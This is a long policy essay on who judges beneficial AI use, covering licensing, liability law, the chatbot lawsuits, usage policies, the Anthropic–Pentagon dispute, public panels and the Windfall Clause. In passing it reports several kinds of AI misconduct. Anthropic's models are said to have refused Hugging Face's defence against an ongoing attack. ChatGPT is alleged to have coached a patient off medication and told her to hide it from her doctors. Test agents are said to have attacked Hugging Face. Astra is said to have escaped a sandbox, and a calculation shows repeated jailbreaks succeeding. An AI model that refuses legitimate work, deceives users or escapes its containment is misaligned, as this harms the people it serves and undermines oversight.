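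In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against the companion app Replika and then against ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale report that many users suffered emotional distress when they lost access. Leaving the systems in use would have risked other harm, so the regulator had no good option. Requiring permission before use avoids this problem only if the regulator can see the danger before people depend on the system. A companion app harms a lonely user over months, so when its licence came up for renewal, the agency would face the same choice as the Italian regulator.

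The weakest claim is that an agency can sort purposes in advance. Malgieri and Pasquale concede that scholars still have to work out the grounds for denying a licence. Their examples are easy because most people think catching terrorists matters more than catching speeding drivers. Finding missing children, keeping violent fans out of stadiums and spotting shoplifters lie in between, and people who agree on the facts would still disagree about which of these to license.

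### General-purpose models, speech and politics

Licensing by purpose is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. If an agency approved a chatbot for "general assistance", the approval would cover every use without testing any of them. If it approved only named purposes, the company would have to recognise and refuse all others, in conversations that can move from recipes to diets to medicines within minutes. Licensing each sensitive product built on the model, such as hiring software, would leave out what people do with a chatbot at home. Malgieri and Pasquale saw part of this gap and criticised the draft AI Act for requiring no prior assessment of chatbots, although one had encouraged at least one suicide. But if chatbots needed licences, the agency would again have to decide which purposes to approve.

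Unforeseen uses are a problem for licensing whether they are helpful or harmful. The Parkinson's finding was unforeseen, since people don't use search engines to get neurological examinations. Malgieri and Pasquale's allowance for research would protect that discovery, but outside research, a rule that makes new uses unlawful by default would delay each one until somebody applied for permission. Unforeseen harmful uses, meanwhile, would fall under licences granted for other purposes.

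In the United States, licensing could also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Malgieri and Pasquale compare their licence to a parade permit, which balances the marchers' rights against safe streets. They cite a 2021 ruling in a case against Clearview AI, a face recognition company. The Illinois court applied a less demanding test to a biometric privacy law because the law did not depend on the content of speech. This reasoning suits face recognition better than chatbots. A parade permit sets the route and time without controlling what the banners say, but an agency that approved a chatbot for companionship and not for political argument would be judging content. American courts are especially hostile to restrictions on speech before it is heard.

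Licensing may not give citizens the democratic say over technology that Malgieri and Pasquale hope for, because the government of the day decides whom to call a terrorist, and its police would be among the main applicants for face recognition. Malgieri and Pasquale warn of police who scan the faces at a protest and immediately learn the marchers' names, addresses and jobs. An agency that answers to the minister who wants those names gives the marchers little protection. Publishing the justification for each licence, as they propose, would help outsiders object. Italy's judges are also more independent of the minister than an agency would be.

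An agency that approves purposes also has to weigh benefits, and it matters whether the law makes this explicit. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, traced the phrase to the EU's rules on medical devices. Under those rules, reducing a risk must not worsen the balance of benefit and risk, but the draft left this out. When the Commission insisted on a strict reading for medical devices, the bodies that certify them reported that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised companies to keep their economic calculations in a separate document, so the weighing continued out of sight.

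The final AI Act requires risks to be reduced as far as "technically feasible", which still doesn't test whether a precaution is worth its cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a standard of reasonableness, with an open comparison of costs and benefits and a say for the people affected. They drew partly on negligence law, which courts apply after harm has happened.

### How a court weighs usefulness

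To win a negligence case, an injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A defendant is careless if

*B* < *PL*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss.

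Suppose a chatbot company could add a safeguard that stops its chatbot from planning changes to prescribed medicines and sends users to a doctor or pharmacist. The safeguard would cost $2 million a year and prevent an average of one death a year. If a court values a life at $10 million, leaving the safeguard out is careless, because the company saves $2 million a year while exposing its users to an expected loss of $10 million a year.

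Product liability depends on the product, not the company's behaviour, so a design can be defective even if its makers were careful. Many American courts use the risk-utility test, in which they compare the design with a safer feasible one and decide whether the extra safety would have been worth its cost, including any loss to users. The safeguard might also worsen the answers given to five million people a year who ask harmless questions about their medicines. If each loses help worth $1, the safeguard costs $7 million in all and prevents $10 million of harm, so the design without it is defective. If each loses help worth $2, the safeguard costs $12 million and the design without it is not defective.

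Only the value of an ordinary answer has changed. A court that applies the risk-utility test is therefore judging benefit, just as a licensing agency would. Its task is narrower, because it compares two versions of one product and does not have to add up all the good that a general-purpose model does. It also knows what went wrong. But the jury sees the grieving family and not the five million people who would get slightly worse answers, so it may undervalue their loss.

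The claimant often has to prove that a safer design was available. But the California Supreme Court held in 1978, in *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, that once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California, where OpenAI is based, thus already has Malgieri and Pasquale's reversed burden of proof, but it applies only after an injury.

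### The chatbot cases

The first prominent American test involved the companion app Character.AI, which Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design and declined, at that stage, to treat its output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the comfort companion apps give against the harm they can do.

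Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son, Adam, to take his own life. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed, among other things, Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use". One would expect this defence from the maker of a general-purpose product, which can call any harmful use unintended but will find it harder to argue that the use was unforeseeable.

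A suit filed on 27 October 2026 tests that argument in medicine. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, died in February after stopping her medication. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, her parents allege that ChatGPT planned the withdrawal and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. The New York Times found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. If so, the use was visible in the conversation as it happened. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it had since withdrawn the model, an older one, and that ChatGPT does not replace medical care. No court had ruled on the claims.

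The family's lawyers rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models behave. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, while the guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," the lawyers argue in the complaint. Under the risk-utility test, this is evidence that a safer design was feasible, but it does not show that the added safety was worth what users would lose. Refusing to copy a novel deprives users of little, whereas OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and some of them have no doctor to ask. Refusing only to plan changes to prescribed doses would deprive those people of far less than refusing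 to discuss medicines at all.

Wan's parents also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Medicine already requires permission by purpose, since anyone may discuss health but only licensed people may treat patients. If a court accepted the claim, it would extend that requirement to chatbots without any new law.

Cause is harder to prove in other cases. A suicide can have many causes, and a chatbot's part may be impossible to separate from the rest. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes two people who claim that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. To prove this, they would have to show what their mental health would have been without it. The family of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI over the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. The court will have to decide how much care a company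 owes to strangers whom a user might attack.

### Europe's rules on defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that courts will consider a system's ability to keep learning after release and the effect of updates under the manufacturer's control. The test is framed around safety, but judges can hardly ignore usefulness, since people accept risks from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a cough sweet.

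Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence once a claim looks plausible. If the company refuses, the court may presume that the product was defective, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). A patient whose tumour the scan reader missed could therefore ask for the program's test results without first knowing how it works. The company can rebut the presumption, so the burden of proof shifts only partly.

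Only natural persons, not companies, can claim under the new EU Product Liability Directive. Damage now includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a user of an AI companion might claim for depression but not for loneliness. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. The 1985 rules still cover older products and will run alongside the new ones for about ten years. National governments had to turn the directive into their own law, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (4 December 2026) noted that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

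The directive probably would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, both because the victims were companies and because the agents came from an internal test, not a product on the market. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over someone's fault, partly by letting courts presume that the fault had caused what the AI did. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

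Dispute over the withdrawal resumed after the agent incidents. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) described a growing debate over who should answer for harm during testing, before any commercial release. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. That does not answer the call for liability rules, because fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, not to victims.

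National law may fill some of the gap. According to Mondaq, the Italian decree includes a rebuttable presumption that the AI system caused the harm, powers to obtain evidence, and a right to sue the liability insurer directly. Italy thus requires permission before police use a sensitive system and makes it easier to bring claims after any system does harm. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed extending strict liability to software and AI on 8 October 2026, but it does not expect to report until late 2027.

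### Harms that each method handles badly

Courts deal poorly with harm that shows up only in statistics. Version A of the scan reader described earlier missed five tumours among 100 patients in the smaller group, and version B missed nine. Suppose a hospital buys version B, and version A would have missed only five of those nine. Four patients have lost their chance of early treatment because the hospital chose version B, but nobody can tell which four. Each of the nine can show only a 44% chance (4 ÷ 9) that version A would have found the tumour. Civil courts in America and Britain usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all nine could lose their cases. An agency that tested both versions beforehand would see the difference.

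Liability also gives a company's owners too little reason to prevent harm that would exceed what the company could pay. An epidemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million, but the owners of a bankrupt company lose no more than their investment. Insurance would help only up to the limit of the policy. This gap in liability is the strongest reason to require permission in advance for a system like the vaccine assistant.

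Agencies do worse with harm that nobody predicted or that grows out of ordinary use. An agency reviewing ChatGPT before its release could have tested it on medical questions, but would probably not have tried hundreds of messages from one frightened patient over several weeks. A court can examine that conversation, but only after the patient has died. Neither method would help the lonely man much, because an agency would see the harm too late and he would have no diagnosed illness to sue over.

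Malgieri and Pasquale want licensing to work alongside liability. If a company had to publish its justification, an injured person could use it in court to show what the company had promised and known. But approval can also protect the company from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration's full approval of a medical device blocks most state-law claims that its design was unsafe. A legislature that introduced licences for AI uses would have to say whether a licensed company could still be sued. If it could not, people harmed by a use the agency had mistakenly approved would have no claim against the company.

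Neither prior approval nor liability helps people who never receive a useful system. A patient whose hospital cannot afford an AI scan reader has no defective product to sue over, and an agency has no application to review until a company seeks to sell one there.

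## Company policies and public panels as judges of beneficial use

When neither an agency nor a court judges a use of AI, the developer does. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model has to decide which requests the model will answer, and for whom. Two such decisions became matters of national security in 2026. OpenAI limited its strongest hacking tools to a few chosen organisations, and Anthropic refused two military uses of its models. Both companies had asked members of the public how their models should behave, but neither consulted a public panel about these decisions.

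### How a usage policy works

A usage policy is the part of a developer's contract that lists what customers may not do with its models. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, security workers who join that programme still may not copy data out of other people's systems, make or spread malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. OpenAI says its usage policies complement the Model Spec, its rules for the models, in a text reproduced in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*.

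A thief will not keep to a contract, so developers enforce their policies in layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the layers around its model GPT-6 Astra:

- OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests.
- Classifiers, which are separate programs, scan for signs of abuse.
- Later checks look for abuse that got through, so that OpenAI can disrupt it.
- Customers whom OpenAI rates as higher risk get refusals on a wider range of questions.

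No layer is reliable alone. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would get at least one answer out of Astra with probability

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and the other layers would stop some of them. But the calculation shows why OpenAI monitors accounts as well as single requests.

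Developers also can't tell a request's purpose from its wording. A hospital's security engineer and a thief might use the same words to ask a model to find flaws in the hospital's records system. For the most dangerous abilities, developers therefore judge the person asking and give access only to selected customers.

### Astra's selected testers

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework, the internal policy it uses to decide on safeguards. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one assessment, Astra broke out of a browser's protected environment and ran commands on the computer underneath. In a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws, Astra found and used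 two more that were not yet public.

OpenAI planned to release Astra to its customers but reserve advanced security work for a small group of "alpha testers". It would later widen access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reported that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

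The case for restricting access is strong, because the same ability can be used to repair software or attack it, and defenders need a head start. OpenAI could also act at once on test results that few outsiders had seen. Its choice of testers is harder to assess, because it published detailed evidence that Astra was dangerous but only a general description of who would get early access. It also announced no way for rejected applicants to appeal. According to Forlini, OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it was choosing among potential customers.

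OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work by people outside the group, including tasks unrelated to security, and expected them to obstruct users more than it ultimately intends. Hugging Face had already met this problem in July 2026. When it tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack by OpenAI's agents, the models refused, and Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model. The refusals gave no protection against an attack that was already under way. Hugging Face had an alternative only because the Chinese developer had released a model that anyone could run without the developer's permission.

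OpenAI has tried to help defenders who have less money. It promised $10 million in credits to security teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws, a condition that favours established teams. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), a directory page updated in 2026, also lists a $1 billion OpenAI initiative for poorly funded defenders of services such as water, power and local government. The initiative could greatly help a rural water company, but OpenAI decides who qualifies.

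### The uses Anthropic refused

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic held a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. The department then demanded the right to "all lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision.

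In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians, and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It added that, as far as it knew, these exceptions had not affected a single government mission. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that operational decisions belonged to the military and described the exceptions as limits on broad areas of use.

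The government did much more than end the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March 2026 President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

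| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Early ruling | 26 March: for Anthropic | 8 April: refusal to suspend the designation |
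| Main ruling | 27 August: designation set aside | 25 September: designation upheld, two votes to one |

In August the California judge, Rita Lin, called the government's record "slim" and held that a company enforcing the limits in its contract in good faith was not an adversary engaged in sabotage. The D.C. Circuit judges were more sympathetic to the government from the start. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), their April order on Anthropic's emergency motion, they weighed Anthropic's possible financial losses against the danger of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI during a war. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes this reasoning.

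Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the September ruling, reasoned that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating the product, whatever Anthropic's motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts because it appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". She warned that the government could now designate any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing lawful restrictions the government disliked. National Law Review similarly suggested that an ordinary software supplier might count as a risk if it can cut off customers for not paying.

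On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but other federal agencies could still buy Claude.

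Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons or mass surveillance would do more good than harm. The judges disagreed about the word "manipulate", and the outcome left open who should judge these uses.

### The case for and against company judgement

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was largely a technical claim about reliability, which the company was well placed to judge because developers know their models better than anyone else. Its objection to mass surveillance was a moral and legal claim, and building language models gives a company no special authority on fundamental rights.

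Companies can also act quickly. OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards and restricted access to it within weeks, while the first European standard under the AI Act took more than three years. And a company bears some responsibility for what it sells. Seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, made this argument in support of Anthropic in October. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that no company can keep a promise of safe development if any safeguard the department dislikes "invites a supply-chain risk designation".

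The main objection is that nobody elected these companies. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses, though he accepted that a company may decline the government's business. His argument is a reasonable one for ending the contract, but the department could have done that without calling Anthropic a security risk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* describes the designation as meant for a different problem, infiltration by foreign adversaries.

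Commercial interest does not explain Anthropic's refusal very well. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, drawing on Reuters and Al Jazeera, reports that Anthropic claims it lost billions of dollars in business. A reputation for caution may attract other customers, though, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November. A small company that depended on one government contract might have given in, so a company's wealth can affect which uses it refuses.

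A single company's refusal may not prevent the use either, because the customer can go to another capable developer. The Pentagon and OpenAI announced a deal at almost the same time as the designation. If all the capable developers refuse, a handful of companies has made the decision for the whole country. Most citizens may well agree with the refusal, but they had no part in it.

### Asking the public

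OpenAI acknowledged this problem in May 2023, when it wrote that no individual, company or country should dictate how AI behaves. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems. Each test needed at least 500 participants. OpenAI wanted a broadly representative group to deliberate and reach a decision in the open. Nearly 1,000 teams applied.

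The teams tried different methods. One built a chatbot that presented people with scenarios and summarised the values behind their answers on cards, which they could correct. Another gave participants tokens to spread over several statements, so they could show how strongly they felt. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found opinions changing from one day to the next. The Collective Dialogues project produced guidelines on divisive subjects, including vaccine information, that had the support of more than 72% of people in each group of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

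Anthropic went further in October 2023 and trained a model on the public's answers. Its usual method, Constitutional AI, trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers using a written list of principles, called the constitution. *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered such a list from the public. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, who voted on proposed rules for a chatbot or added their own on Polis, an online platform for large discussions.

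*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that four researchers from the two organisations turned the most popular statements into principles by grouping and rewriting them by hand. The public list had 75 principles and Anthropic's own had 58, with an overlap of about half, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic seeks public help to govern AI models* (2023). The model trained on the public list showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and religion, than the one trained on Anthropic's list, and did equally well on other tasks. It is hard to say which principles reduced the bias. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write such constitutions, found no earlier research on how far a model follows any particular principle in its list.

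By 2025 OpenAI was asking people to compare answers instead of asking them for general rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Their disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

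The 80% is less impressive than it sounds. Random choice would have produced about 50% if OpenAI counted agreement on which of two answers was better. OpenAI also noted that the model had learned from human preference data before the study, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than a match between the Model Spec and the public's views.

OpenAI and Anthropic adopted only a little of what they heard:

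- After the 2023 grants, OpenAI set up a team to collect public input and build it into its models. It did not announce any change to its models' rules.
- Anthropic took one principle from its experiment, on respect for disability rights, into the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. Staff had written most of the rest.
- After the 2025 study, OpenAI accepted some changes to the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) mentions new guidelines on generating political content.

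### Four objections to the panels

The most obvious objection is that 1,000 people are too few to represent everyone who uses a chatbot. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* supports a rule, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

When 1,000 people split evenly on a question, the margin of error is three percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. But the average country outside the United States contributed only about 37 people to OpenAI's 2025 study, which gives a margin of 16 points. Small samples also include few people with relevant experience. If one adult in a hundred had epilepsy, a panel of 1,000 would include about ten people who could explain what it is like to want to stop taking the medicine.

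Recruitment is a worse problem than sample size, because enlarging an unrepresentative sample does not make it more accurate. Some of the grant teams found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. Speech recognition software worked poorly in Tagalog and other Filipino languages, and in 2025 participants had to read English. The studies were most likely to miss people who have little contact with AI, although it may be used to make decisions about them too.

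The companies also chose the questions. In 2023 OpenAI gave teams a list, though they could write their own. Some questions were important, such as when an AI assistant should offer emotional support or give medical advice. But OpenAI limited the grants to how models behave and explicitly excluded the distribution of benefits. Nobody asked the participants who should get a powerful model first, what it should cost, or whether the military should have it. In the 2025 study, OpenAI chose the prompts and the answers that people could rank. The Polis experiment was the most open of the three because participants could propose their own rules, although the organisers then edited them.

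Majorities can override minorities in any vote. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper comparing AI training with legal reasoning, criticizes Anthropic's experiment as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants chose would govern everybody. In every Collective Dialogues session, a few people strongly believed that an assistant should never refuse certain questions, and they lost whenever the group voted by majority.

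One remedy is to require support in each group. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a rule that AI companions must switch off at midnight, and 100 of them use a companion every night. If 20% of those users and 70% of the other 900 people support the rule, it passes by 650 votes to 350. It fails if it also needs a majority among the users. This requirement protects the people most affected by the rule, but it gives every group a veto, and someone has to decide which groups count. If the organisers grouped people only by political party, the results would not show the users' opposition separately.

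The most serious objection is that the results do not bind anyone. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding". In 2025 its reviewers decided which proposals to accept, and OpenAI was less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules. It did not ask the participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant. The reviewers had reason to hesitate, because people who rank single answers do not see the effects of a rule across millions of conversations. For example, they might like a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if a campaign sent a different one to every voter.

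A binding vote would be a poor way to decide if the panel had not heard this argument. But a company could promise in advance to accept a panel's decision on certain subjects, after giving the panel time and evidence, or to publish its reasons for each refusal. OpenAI did part of this in 2025, when it published both the proposals it had adopted and those it had not. Without such a promise, consulting a panel is closer to market research than to holding a vote.

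### Elected lawmakers and deliberation

Unlike the panels, a legislature gets its authority from elections, can bind every developer at once, and can make rules about price, access and military use as well as about a chatbot's answers. Congress could settle the argument between Anthropic and the Defense Department by deciding when the armed forces may use AI for surveillance or in weapons. Voters could then influence what "all lawful use" means, and suppliers would not have to fill gaps in the law with their own contract terms.

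But Congress is slow. National Law Review predicted narrow laws on subjects such as child safety, with a comprehensive AI law unlikely in the near term. Meanwhile, federal purchasing contracts are among the main sources of rules for AI, so a dispute over two contract terms took the place of a national decision on autonomous weapons. Elected majorities can also neglect minorities, although constitutional rights limit what they may do.

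*Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) proposes a way for policymakers to consult before they decide, guided by the question of benefit to society. Fourie argues that regulators focus too much on controlling AI systems and too little on what people could gain from them. His example is the European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act, which listed six problems to solve. Only one concerned missed benefits, and the Commission described it in terms of Europe's competitiveness. Fourie would add an assessment of benefit to the existing work on risk. Like London and Heidari, he draws on Amartya Sen's capability approach, but he gives equal attention to the opportunities open to people.

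His framework has three parts, which he calls spaces. In the coordinative space, the participants agree on rules and procedures. In the communicative space, they argue over what the issue means. In the decision space, policymakers choose a response and are accountable for it. If officials applied the framework to AI companions, they might first settle who takes part, such as users, their families, doctors and developers. The participants would then discuss whether talking to a program can count as company and what the users might lose. Finally, a minister would choose between a law, a public information campaign, funding for alternatives such as social clubs, and doing nothing.

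This would fix several faults of the company panels. Participants would discuss a product's purpose as well as rank its answers, and voters could remove the government that made the final choice. Fourie also rejects relying on self-regulation. He warns of "regulatory gifting", in which well-meaning policymakers change a regulator's role in ways that favour the companies it regulates.

Companies could dominate these discussions, as they can dominate standards committees. Deliberation also may not produce agreement. People who understand each other perfectly may still disagree about whether reducing loneliness matters more than freedom of choice, and the minister then has to decide. Unlike a developer, the minister would have to defend that decision to parliament and to the people it affects.

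The possible judges of beneficial use compare as follows:

| Judge | Source of authority | Expertise | Speed | Means of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Contract and control of the model | Deep knowledge of the model, less of medicine, war or ethics | Days to weeks | Complaint to the company, or a competitor |
| Public panel | Its resemblance to the public, if someone agrees to listen | Personal experience, little technical knowledge | Weeks to months | Usually none |
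| Legislature | Election | General, with help from staff and hearings | Often years | Constitutional courts and the next election |
| Licensing agency | Statute | Specialists, if it can recruit them | Months to years | Courts |
| Court | Constitution and statute | Law, with help from expert witnesses | Months to years, usually after harm | Higher courts |
| Standards body | A government's request, or use of its standards in laws and contracts | Engineers, many of them from companies | Years | Comments on drafts, or objections to the authority that adopts the standard |
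| Auditor | Contract, sometimes with a state licence | Testing and record-keeping | Weeks to months | Another auditor, or a regulator |

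## Ways to share the gains, within and between countries

A company, panel or legislature can decide that a use of AI is beneficial without ensuring that anyone receives the benefit. Safety rules don't require developers to share money, access or a say in decisions, so a developer can test its models, report incidents and pass every audit while keeping all its profits and choosing its own customers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examined the EU AI Act for rules on the fair distribution of benefits from AI agents and found it lacking. The American frontier laws do little better, apart from California's unfunded plan for a public computing cluster.

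Proposals for sharing gains within a country differ mainly in what triggers the sharing, which may be an extreme profit, a licence to operate, each use of a model, or a company's growth past a certain size.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that a company could not earn without transformative breakthroughs in AI. A company would sign while such profits were still unlikely, and would owe nothing unless it earned them.

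The amount depends on the company's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. This keeps inflation and ordinary growth from triggering the clause. The rates work like income tax brackets, so each applies only to the profit inside its bracket. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, which gives these figures:

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
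|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

For a company in the 20% bracket, with profit *P* and world output *G*, the donation *D* is

*D* = 0.01 × (0.01*G* − 0.001*G*) + 0.20 × (*P* − 0.01*G*)

A company with $2 trillion in annual profit would owe $10.8 billion on the part between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion, and $160 billion on the part above $1.2 trillion. The total, $170.8 billion, is about 8.5% of its profit. A company with $1 trillion in profit would owe $8.8 billion.

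Companies can reach the lowest rate without any breakthrough in AI. Saudi Aramco made $111 billion selling oil in 2018, about 0.13% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted small payments at this stage to test the arrangements and to show that signatories meant to keep their word. Serious sharing begins at 1% of world output, which no company has come near. The clause therefore does nothing about ordinary commercial gains, and a company that made $2 billion a year selling the scan reader to rich hospitals would owe nothing.

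Signing early is cheap because the company will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060 and then owing $488 billion a year. They put the expected cost of that promise, in 2019, at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave that year. (Discounting payments that start in 2060 at their 10% rate gives closer to $1 billion, but either sum is small for a promise with no end date.) At a 20% chance, the same promise would cost about $13 billion.

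The timing of a Windfall Clause also matters legally. American courts usually let directors give company money away if the gift could plausibly help the company, and they judge the decision by what the directors knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. He later made $5.3 billion from them, which would have been absurd pay if the board had foreseen it. A board that signed the clause today would find it harder to argue that a payout was unlikely, so shareholders would have a stronger case against it than in 2019.

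Someone must also be able to sue if a company breaks its promise to benefit humanity. No individual clearly has that right, so a workable contract would probably have to name a trustee and let it inspect the company's accounts. O'Keefe and colleagues called monitoring and enforcement a significant task and left the design for later.

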